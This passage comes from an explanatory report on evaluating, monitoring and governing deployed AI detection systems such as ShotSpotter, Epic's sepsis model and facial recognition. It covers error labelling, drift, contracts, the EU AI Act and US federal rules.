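Verification bias may explain part of that difference. Police usually learn about a wounded person from a caller or a hospital, even if no sensor detects the shot. They may learn about a reckless discharge only because an alert sent them to look for casings, so discharges the system missed never enter the records. The 70% figure is therefore probably the better estimate of recall.

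Even that figure may be slightly too high. Chicago had about five alerts an hour across more than 100 square miles. If they had been evenly spread, about 7% of missed shootings would have had an unrelated alert within half a mile and within an hour before or after. The police department's list gives a lower detection rate, with no alert for 41% of fatal and nonfatal shootings in the covered area.

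A lawyer for SoundThinking called the journalists' data "highly selective and misleading" and said the police had never found the company in breach, although the city would have gained financially from doing so. The lack of a breach finding is weaker evidence that the system performed well if Chicago measured performance the way New York did. Chicago had about 42,000 alerts a year, and its police emailed the company about missed or wrongly located shootings at least 575 times in 2023. New York's formula would give a score of nearly 99% for those numbers.

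In 2022 the system missed a shooting of 55 rounds that wounded two men. A company executive admitted in an internal email that nearby sensors had not been working properly, a problem that no change to the classifier would have fixed.

### The people who listen

SoundThinking's reviewers remove many false alerts by dismissing most of the sounds that the sensors pick up. They can also dismiss a real shooting, and then the police get no alert. In Manhattan in 2022, 57 of the 213 known misses, about a quarter, were shootings that the sensors had detected but that software or a reviewer had rejected. Better microphones might not have prevented these misses.

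AP described a confidential 19-page guide for ShotSpotter's reviewers, who consider whether a sound has the rhythm of gunfire, whether its waveform resembles "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether they feel completely certain. The company told AP that human review makes the process more accurate and consistent. Reviewers alter nearly 10% of reports, according to Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Employees Not Only Have The Power To Alter Gunshot Reports*, but that figure doesn't show how often the changes were right.

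This would be one of the easier stages to test. The company could mix recordings of known gunshots and fireworks into reviewers' queues, and give a random sample of dismissed recordings to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's decision. Both reviewers can still misjudge a muffled recording, so police would also need to fire test shots into a bullet trap at times and places that the reviewers don't know.

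### Labelling errors

New York's police spreadsheet marked confirmed alerts "TRUE" and unconfirmed ones "FALSE". Anyone who later used that column to train or assess software would count every unsettled alert as a mistake. A better record keeps the outcome separate from the cause:

| Label | When to use it | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Evidence other than the alert shows that the event happened | Nothing |
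| False | Someone identified another cause, such as fireworks | Software, threshold or reviewer |
| Undetermined | Nobody found enough evidence either way | Later evidence |
| Wrong place | The event happened, but elsewhere | Sensor positions and clocks |
| Not detected | The event happened but the system registered nothing | Coverage, equipment or software |
| Wrongly dismissed | The system registered the event, but software or a person rejected it | Threshold, or the reviewer's training |
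| Outside the system's limits | The event happened where the system isn't meant to work | Deployment boundary |

Each label should include its date, the evidence for it, and whether the person who chose it had seen the machine's score. Staff should be able to change the label when a hospital report or a video turns up weeks later. New York's police told auditors that later events may confirm some alerts, but the police did not track such cases.

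A company that sells gun-detection software may not count a gun outside a camera's view as an error, but the school still missed a gun. A deployer should therefore keep its own count of misses, including those the provider excludes.

### Why more training can make the gaps worse

Engineers often retrain a classifier on the alerts that people have reviewed, because those already have labels. This can teach it to ignore familiar causes of false positives, such as a particular kind of firework. But the training data contain none of the events that the classifier failed to flag, so retraining doesn't help with the cases it handles worst.

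Poor labels can make those cases even harder. Suppose a gunshot detector catches 90 of 100 shootings in open streets but only 40 of 100 in enclosed courtyards, where the walls distort the sound. Officers find casings after 45 of the detected street shootings and 10 of the courtyard ones, and the department labels the rest "false":

| | Shootings | Detected | Labelled real | Labelled false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
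| Open streets | 100 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Courtyards | 100 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

All these sounds were gunfire, but three-quarters of the courtyard shots the software detected are labeled as something else. After retraining on these labels, it will probably give such sounds lower scores and detect fewer of them. The next round of training will then include even fewer courtyard shootings. The share of alerts that police confirm may rise, because the remaining alerts come mostly from streets where casings are easy to find, and the department may conclude that the system has improved.

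Leaving undetermined alerts out of the training data would avoid the false labels, but the 60 courtyard shootings the detector missed would still be absent. Engineers need to add misses found through 911 calls and hospital records, along with a random sample of dismissed sounds. They should also record how likely each item was to enter the sample. If a reviewer checked one in 300 dismissed sounds, each sampled sound represents 300 dismissed sounds, and engineers should weight it accordingly in training.

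Engineers should keep some known misses and planted events out of training. Before a new version replaces the old one, they can run both on these events and compare recall separately for streets and courtyards.

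## Watching a deployed system for change and deciding when to stop it

A test before launch measures error rates under one set of conditions, and those conditions soon change. Trees grow in front of a camera, an engineer moves it to a higher pole, a police force doubles its watchlist, or the provider installs new software. Someone may also alter the threshold without telling the people who review the alerts. A deployer can notice such changes early if it has a record of normal performance, and can respond quickly if it has already decided when it would stop the system.

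### Three kinds of drift

A change in inputs is a change in what the sensor records. For example, low winter sun throws long shadows, and moving a camera higher makes people look smaller. What counts as a person hasn't changed, but the system receives more images of a kind it handles badly.

A change in base rate is a change in how often real events occur. If police arrest a gang of car thieves, fewer stolen cars pass the plate readers, and the precision of the alerts falls.

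When the link between input and label changes, the same input means something different. If an agency stops removing recovered cars from its list, a perfect plate match becomes weaker evidence of theft. The pictures and scores look the same, so only someone who checks outcomes will notice.

| What changed | What the log shows | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Different brightness, blur or object sizes, and usually different scores | Fix the sensor, or test the system in the new conditions |
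| Base rate | More or fewer high scores, but the usual scores among real events and among false ones | Recalculate the probabilities and reset the threshold |
| Link between input and label | Normal inputs and scores, but more alerts turn out wrong | Correct the reference list, or retrain |
| Software or threshold | A sudden jump on one date | Restore the old version until someone has tested the new one |

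Several of these often happen together. If London's police doubled their watchlist by adding people similar to those already on it, correct and false alerts would both roughly double. Precision would stay at about 99.4%, so it would not reveal the extra false alerts.

A model's performance can decline too slowly to notice from week to week. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on intensive care patients from about nine years after its training period. For every 100 patients, the model missed about one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had originally. On average, that is less than one extra false alarm per 100 patients each year. A hospital that compared each month only with the month before would probably never have noticed the decline, so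 each month's results also have to be compared with the original baseline.

### What to record each week

The baseline should cover several ordinary weeks in which staff checked how the alerts turned out. It should also state the camera positions, the software version, the threshold, the size of any watchlist and the rule for calling an alert correct. After that, the deployer needs to do the following every week:

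1. Count the items scanned, the alerts, and how many alerts staff found correct, false or undetermined.
2. Count the hours each sensor was working and the alerts that nobody answered.
3. Record every change to the software, settings, sensors or lists, with the date and the name of whoever made it.
4. Compare the inputs with the baseline, using simple measures such as brightness and the share of blurred frames.
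5. Compare the scores of all detections with the baseline, including those below the threshold.
6. Plot precision on a control chart, along with recall whenever planted tests provide a figure.

Steps 4 and 5 don't require anyone to know which alerts were right, so they can give a warning on the same day. A common way to compare scores is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring:

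PSI = sum over score bands of (new share − baseline share) × ln(new share ÷ baseline share)

| Score | Baseline share of detections | This week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20–0.40 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.40–0.60 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.60–0.80 | 15% | 20% |
| 0.80–1.00 | 10% | 15% |

If the threshold is 0.60, the share of detections that become alerts has risen from 25% to 35%, so reviewers get 40% more alerts from the same number of detections. Yet the index here is only 0.057, and by a popular rule of thumb any value under 0.1 is too small to matter. A deployer should therefore track the share above the threshold separately.

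Even a large shift in scores doesn't prove that the system has got worse. More people may really be crossing the field.

### A control chart for precision

A control chart plots a measurement over time between two limits that chance alone would seldom cross. Factories have used them since the 1920s. For a baseline precision p and n alerts a week, the usual limits are three standard deviations (three sigma) either side of the baseline:

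limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose a system has a baseline precision of 30% and sends 200 alerts a week. The standard error is 0.032, so limits set three standard errors from the baseline are about 20% and 40%. An ordinary week would have about 60 correct alerts, and a week with 40 or fewer would fall below the lower limit.

If precision is still 30%, that happens by chance only about once in 1,000 weeks. The price of so few false alarms is that the chart is slow to reveal moderate changes:

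| True precision | Chance that a week falls below the limit |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 15% | 98% |

If precision fell to 25%, the deployer would wait about four months on average for a signal. A second chart that pools four weeks at a time would shorten the wait, because the lower limit for 800 alerts is about 25%. That chart would signal the fall in slightly more than half of the four-week periods.

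A school with 20 alerts a week can't use the weekly chart, because the chart's lower limit would be just below zero and even a week with no correct alerts would count as normal. The school would have to pool a term's alerts or rely on planted tests.

The formula assumes that each alert is a separate trial. If a plate reader misreads the same neighbour's car 30 times in a week, staff should count that as one case. They should also allow the same time, say two weeks, for each alert to be confirmed or dismissed before charting it. If guards stop going out to check alerts, fewer will be confirmed even if the software works as well as before.

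Precision above the upper limit also needs an explanation. The system may have improved, or somebody may have raised its threshold, so it now flags only the obvious cases and misses the rest.

### When the number of alerts misleads

Many deployers watch only the number of alerts, because alerts are easy to count. Suppose a system sends 200 alerts in each of two weeks, and 60 of the first week's alerts are correct. In the second week, a dirty lens makes it miss 30 real events it would otherwise have caught, and a loose tarpaulin triggers 30 extra false alerts. The total is unchanged, but precision and recall have both halved.

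A change in the number of alerts can also be hard to interpret. Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, sells a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared its alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems. The number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

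Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. But if the only change had been that healthier patients stayed away, there would still have been about 950 alerts a day, or 14% of patients. The other 410 must have had another source, such as new patients with severe COVID-19, and some of those alerts may well have been correct. Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so we can't tell from their counts whether the model had got worse.

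The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported receiving too many. It didn't need to prove that the alerts were wrong, because correct alerts are also a problem if they arrive faster than nurses can respond, or if they prompt a routine designed for bacterial infections when the patient has a virus.

### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic sepsis model is probably the best-studied alert in routine use, and its early history shows the risk of buying a model based on the developer's figures. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without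 it.

At an alert threshold of 6, recall was 33% and precision 12%. In 1,000 stays with 70 cases of sepsis, the model would flag about 190 patients, catch 23 of the cases and miss 47.

Epic had reported much better results. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when. The researchers thought those codes were too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

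Epic released a second version in 2022, which each health system trains further on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems just after they switched. They set the threshold at each site so that recall was 60%:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score needed for 60% recall | Precision |
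|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The first version's precision at the same recall was only 7% to 14%, so the new version is an improvement. A 2025 study in one emergency department also found that the new version did better, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.77 for the first. But the right threshold varied widely between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases.

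MetroHealth had better precision than Michigan even though it had the lowest rate of sepsis, which by itself would reduce precision. Its false positive rate was 4%, compared with Michigan's 17%. Very sick patients without sepsis look a lot like patients who have it, so sepsis can be both more common and harder to distinguish in a hospital with more severe cases. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a similar pattern in a nine-hospital study of the model's first version, which suggests that such models may be most useful where patients are less ill.

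Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. Over 198,494 visits, a threshold of 9 gave a recall of 82% and a precision of 11% under a definition of sepsis common in research. Precision was 7% under the definition that American authorities use for hospital quality reports and 6% under the one they use for public health surveillance. A hospital that changed its definition halfway through a year could therefore see precision fall by almost half with no change in the software or the patients.

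The way researchers count alerts matters just as much. Wong, Currey and colleagues found a precision of 13% to 26% when they counted each hospital visit once. When they judged every score separately, and counted a high one as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours, precision was 2% to 4%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies evaluate such models patient by patient. Nurses who get repeated alerts about the same patient will feel that the system is much less accurate than those studies report. Hospitals can suppress repeats for some hours, which reduces the workload but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

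Dutta and colleagues also checked performance every week and found no drift. But the test ran from mid-March to the end of August, so it left out most of the winter, when respiratory infections fill the wards.

A silent test also prevents alerts from influencing the outcome they are meant to predict. When staff can see an alert, it may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so they make the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but sepsis rates at the four sites didn't change after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

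Neither 2026 study measured whether the alerts saved lives, and both recommend care with local set-up. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients. They cite a 2025 survey by Paige Nong and colleagues, in which 61% of American hospitals that used predictive models said they had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had tested them for bias. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first version, which had performed worse than the second at all four sites.

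### Deciding in advance when to stop

Official guidance doesn't yet specify which limits a deployer should use. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) compiled monitoring problems for NIST from three workshops and 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society. They focus on generative AI, but much of what they found also applies to cameras and sepsis scores.

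Practitioners told them that trusted standards are lacking, that correct labels arrive late or never, and that drift is hard to detect. Participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and one complained that it was unclear what anyone should do after finding an anomaly. A deployer has to fill that gap itself. For the invented system with 30% precision, whose alerts send a guard to look, the rules might be:

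| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New software, a moved camera, a changed threshold or a watchlist 25% longer | Fresh test before alerts go live again |
| Precision below 20% in one week, or below 25% over four weeks | Find the cause and run a fresh test within a week |
| False alerts cluster just above the threshold, and planted tests show that recall would stay above 80% | Raise the threshold |
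| A sensor fails, or reviewers can't keep up for two shifts running | Return to foot patrols in that area |
| Recall below 60%, an injury after a false alert, or low precision that nobody can explain after two weeks | Stop all alerts |

The numbers would differ elsewhere, and a system whose alerts lead to armed stops needs much stricter ones. Raising the threshold is the wrong response to a flood of false alerts if fog or a dirty lens has lowered the scores of real people, because they would then be even less likely to trigger an alert. It is still the most tempting response, because it takes seconds and stops the complaints.

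A site can return to manual work only if it still has people to do it. One that has dismissed its night patrol can't bring it back in an hour, so the plan should name the people who would take over, and they should practice. Stopping can also do harm, so a hospital that switches off sepsis alerts should have nurses screen patients in some other way. The software can often keep scoring without sending alerts, which gives engineers the data to find the fault.

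The deployer should write these limits before launch because they will be harder to choose fairly afterwards. By then it has spent the money, managers have praised the system in public, and anyone who sees a precision of 19% can argue for a limit of 15%. Staff also come to depend on the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of the Epic model silently, but couldn't because the hospitals already relied on them for patient care.

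### Hempfield's weapons detector

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a new weapon detector from the Pittsburgh company CurvePoint before depending on it. The detector measures how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and looks for patterns that suggest a hidden gun. Reese (2025), in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*, reported that the company had installed it at five doorways that December. The district would sign a contract only if the system met performance targets, and would then pay $60,000 a year for the first three years.

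According to the company, the detector identified concealed weapons in the laboratory with 95% accuracy and a 4% false positive rate. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that at the school it confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made the detector its main security system. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, told a television station. The school turned the detector off and will get its money back.

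CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed "environmental challenges" and said Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment. That is a fair description. The failure did little damage because the system was only being tested and the school still had its OpenGate walk-through detectors. WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reported in September that the district was buying more of these detectors for its five elementary schools, with $121,000 from a federal grant. The district had planned the purchase before the Wi-Fi trial began, so it wasn't a reaction to the result.

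The target was poor, at least as public accounts describe it. If "accuracy" meant the share of all students the detector classified correctly, a detector that never raised an alert would have met the target. If it meant recall, the target set no limit on false alerts.

The district could have calculated, before anyone installed a sensor, that even the 4% false positive rate the company reported from its laboratory would be unworkable at a busy entrance. The superintendent of Chartiers Valley, another district in the trial, told Reese that a high school may have to get 1,000 students through one or two entrances in 20 to 25 minutes. If 4% of them set off a false alert, staff would have to stop 40 students, or about one every half minute. A limit of two false alerts a morning would require a false positive rate of 0.2%, a twentieth of the laboratory rate.

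## Who answers for the system's performance

Hempfield could easily switch off a detector it was only trying out. A police force or hospital that has relied on a system for years cannot do so as easily. By then the provider may run part of the system remotely, and when someone gets hurt, each organisation can blame something the other controlled.

### Eight jobs that begin after launch

| Job | What the provider can see or do | What only the deployer can do |
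|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Knows how scores behaved in its own tests, and can set a default or lock the range | Judge what a miss and a wrongful stop cost locally, and how many alerts staff can answer |
| Reference lists | May see the length of a list and the quality of its pictures | Add, correct and remove entries |
| Reviewers | Can write the training course and measure how fast people clear alerts | Hire them, set their shifts and give them authority to say no |
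| Error review | Can trace why the software gave a picture its score | Find out what officers found at the scene |
| Updates | Writes new versions and can often install them remotely | Test them on its own cameras |
| Incident reports | Can check whether other customers have the same fault | Learn that someone was hurt or wrongly held |
| Redress | Can supply the logs | Apologise, pay and clear the person's record |
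| Shutdown | Can switch off the service for every customer | Bring back patrols or manual checks |

Both the deployer and the provider need to take part in reviewing errors. When Flock and Roseville argued about misread plates, the police had counted the errors and Flock had the code. If a deployer sends its provider a batch of labelled errors every month, the provider can look for the cause and tell the deployer whether other customers have the same problem.

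The deployer is responsible for staffing human review, whatever the contract says, and that staffing can lapse even if nobody changes the system. The title of Will (2026), *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, gives the view of an IT official at the US Agriculture Department. An agency facing such cuts can raise the alert threshold, let the system do less, or stop using it. If it changes nothing, its policy will still promise human review, but reviewers will have less and less time for each alert.

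### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, alleged in a December 2023 complaint that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had neglected most of these jobs. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. After an alert, staff might follow or search a customer, order them to leave or call the police. In one case, they searched an 11-year-old girl.

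The FTC alleged that Rite Aid:

- did not test the software's accuracy before using it, or ask its suppliers whether they had
- filled a watchlist of tens of thousands of people with poor pictures, some of them from security cameras and employees' phones
- gave staff too little training, including on the risk of false matches
- had no procedure for tracking false matches once the system was running

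The lack of tracking made the other failures harder to notice. Over five days, a single watchlist entry triggered more than 900 alerts at over 130 stores across the country. No one would visit that many stores in that time, so counting alerts per entry would have exposed the problem before anyone compared faces.

Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations and settled, so no court ruled on them. The company said it had piloted the system in a limited number of stores and had stopped using it more than three years earlier. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms built from them.

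The order set conditions, which any deployer could copy, for using other biometric surveillance systems and for using facial recognition after the ban. Rite Aid would have to test a system before launch and regularly afterwards, train its operators, tell people when it put them on a watchlist or acted against them, and investigate their complaints. It would have to stop using the system if it couldn't control the risks. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so it won't have to show that it can meet these conditions.

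The FTC did not charge Rite Aid's suppliers in that case, but it can act against suppliers too. In November 2024 it settled with Evolv, the weapons detection company whose scanners Nashville's schools later bought, over the company's claims that its product could find weapons while ignoring harmless objects. Evolv had to let some school customers cancel their contracts. Neither settlement compensated people whom staff had wrongly stopped.

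### What contracts promise

One of Rite Aid's suppliers stated in its contract that it gave no warranty of the product's accuracy or reliability. A buyer who accepts such a disclaimer takes on the risk of errors in software it cannot inspect, so the buyer's own testing becomes more important.

Even if the contract has no disclaimer, the buyer may recover little, because software companies commonly cap their liability at a year's fees. If a city pays $60,000 a year for a detector and a wrongful arrest costs it $300,000, such a cap lets it recover at most a fifth of its loss. The contract may also require the city to indemnify the provider, that is, to cover the provider's losses from a claim. The city would then have to pay the provider's costs if the victim sued both.

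An accuracy guarantee is useful only if it covers both missed events and false alerts. New York's contract with ShotSpotter's maker set a numerical performance standard, but false alerts raised the score. A better contract would set a minimum recall on planted events and a maximum number of confirmed false alerts. It would also fix the threshold used in both tests and specify who decides whether an alert was false.

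The pass mark has to allow for chance. Suppose a provider promises 85% recall and the deployer plants 200 events a year. If the contract requires 170 detections, a system with a true recall of exactly 85% will fail nearly half the time. If it requires 160, that system will fail about 2% of the time, while one with a true recall of 75% will fail about 94% of the time.

Contracts often leave it unclear who may change the threshold, even though that setting can affect how many people the software wrongly matches. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition software, at its default threshold of 80%, to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that it recommended 99% for police work, and that its own test of Congress at that setting produced no false matches.

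But Amazon had only recommended that setting. Customers chose their own, and nothing required them to use the one Amazon knew was safe. A sheriff's office in Oregon, one of Amazon's best-known police customers, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not use a threshold at all.

A deployer can also choose a poor setting under pressure. According to the FTC's complaint against Evolv, a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and a student used the knife to stab another student. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

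The contract should therefore limit the threshold to the range the provider has tested, and allow only the deployer's system owner to change it within that range. Any change outside the range should require both parties' agreement and a new test. A contract may not exist, however. The Los Angeles police, for example, had no written agreement on how Flock must protect data from another supplier's cameras.

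### How the EU AI Act divides the work

For high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act sets much of this division in law. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep any system logs they control for at least six months. Deployers that control the input data must also make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose, a duty that could cover a watchlist full of blurred pictures.

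Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's much heavier duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a "substantial modification" to one
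- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk

A shop that buys customer-counting software and adapts it to recognise known shoplifters by their faces would probably fall into the last group. The original provider would then have to help the shop by providing information, unless it had clearly stated that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. A police force that moves the threshold within the range the provider assessed should therefore remain a deployer, but it might not if it sets the threshold far outside that range. A deployer can also keep that status after retraining the system locally if the provider planned for the retraining, as Epic did with the second version of its sepsis model.

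Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout each system's lifetime, including data from deployers. However, this requirement does not cover sensitive operational data from police forces. A company that sells facial recognition to the police may therefore learn least about how it performs in police work, where a false match does the most harm.

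Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. This period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that waits a week to tell the provider uses up much of the provider's time. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a wrongful detention could count. A cancelled gun alert that reaches the police but harms nobody probably would not, although the underlying fault is the same.

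The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties along with Article 14, so police forces and border agencies do not have to meet them yet. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that obligations on high-risk systems in biometrics, law enforcement and border management will start on 2 December 2027. Obligations for AI in products covered by EU safety law will start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas.

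Many systems will have longer to comply, because Article 111 exempts products already on the market when the rules start unless their design later changes significantly. The 2024 Act gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply even without such a change. A police force that buys a face matcher in 2027 could therefore use it for years before Article 26 applies. The new law may help sooner with detecting bias, because it gives organisations a wider legal basis for processing personal data for that purpose, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Many deployers have not compared false alerts between groups, and some cite privacy law as the reason.

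### What US federal agencies must do

Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office (OMB) has set the rules for US federal agencies' use of AI since April 2025. Its safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. Many surveillance uses are presumed to be high-impact, including facial recognition in public places, weapon detection by law enforcement and tracking private vehicles over time.

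For each high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the system before deployment
2. complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system and the signature of the official who accepts the risk
3. monitor its performance and any harm it does
4. train and assess its operators
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
6. offer people a timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate
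7. take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate

An agency that can't see the provider's code or data still has to test the system, for example by feeding it cases and checking the results. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to implement all seven practices, and had to stop any use that did not comply.

An agency can avoid the practices in three ways. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer has certified them. An official can also decide that a system on the list of those presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact.

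Agencies have used reclassification far more than waivers. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted about 3,600 uses, 12% of them high-impact. Agencies had decided that another 110 were not high-impact, although the memorandum presumed they were. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found almost no waivers. One of the few was at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool that wasn't high-impact anyway.

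The same survey found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in its safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses by the deadline and withdrawn four others from active use. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified some of their uses as "not high-impact". Homeland Security (DHS) and the Justice Department were among the agencies that had published no update.

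In January, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and 46 others that it had presumed were high-impact but decided were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had been using it since May 2025 without a fail-safe, an appeal process or a finished impact assessment.

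The department's next update came in July, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS had filled in most of the missing safeguards. But the department had also moved ICE's licence plate reader from operational use back to a pilot and deleted the entries about its safeguards. The tool had been in operation since September 2025, and the inventory gave no reason for the change.

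Even a complete entry may include little about errors. The Government Accountability Office found that the January inventory contained the required information, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* notes that the inventory gave little detail on how immigration enforcement tools perform.

The border towers are among the 46 uses that DHS decided were not high-impact. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, quotes the department's reason, that the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. She replies that the alerts determine where the government sends armed officers. An agent looks at the picture first, but if nobody would have gone there without the alert, it is hard to deny that the alert was a principal basis for going. OMB states that a system can be high-impact whether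 or not a person oversees the decision.

A revised DHS directive took effect in September 2026 and gave the department's chief AI officer even more discretion. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the officer can now waive any of the directive's requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a rule with a built-in "off switch" is not a rule.

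A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's conditions should still apply to its own seven practices. Those conditions do not cover the surveillance ban, which comes from the directive. Bowman points out that the officer can lift the ban without an independent review, notice to Congress or an expiry date.

Federal contracts may fill some of the gaps. M-25-21 advises agencies to consider terms on performance monitoring and to ensure that providers don't train their software on the test data. In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, issued a long-awaited contract clause for AI. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) found that some commenters on earlier drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

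### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the system and of the organisations behind it. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

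In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, after facial recognition software matched his driving licence photograph with a blurred picture of the thief. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that the three companies behind the software blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

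The investigation was poor. The detective had shown Williams's photograph to a security contractor who had seen only a video of the theft, so her identification added almost no evidence. But the chief had estimated that the software would identify the wrong person about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. The department had chosen to use it and had no rule that would have stopped the arrest. In a 2024 settlement, the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match, a rule that did more than the discipline to prevent another such arrest.

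An operator who is at fault can still take too much of the blame. In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Federal investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment.

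Blame can extend beyond the operator. The British board that investigated the loss of an RAF Tornado to a Patriot missile in 2003 criticised the missile system's stored criteria, the rules and the training, all of which other people had chosen. Where blame falls may depend on who investigates. A safety board wants to prevent the next accident, so it examines the whole system, while a prosecutor has to identify a defendant and an employer may want to close the matter.

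### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise that people keep their discretion, and seven require oversight to be "meaningful". He finds that this oversight does not work because people are bad at correcting algorithms. He also finds that, because people assume it works, agencies can adopt poor systems and then blame their staff for the errors.

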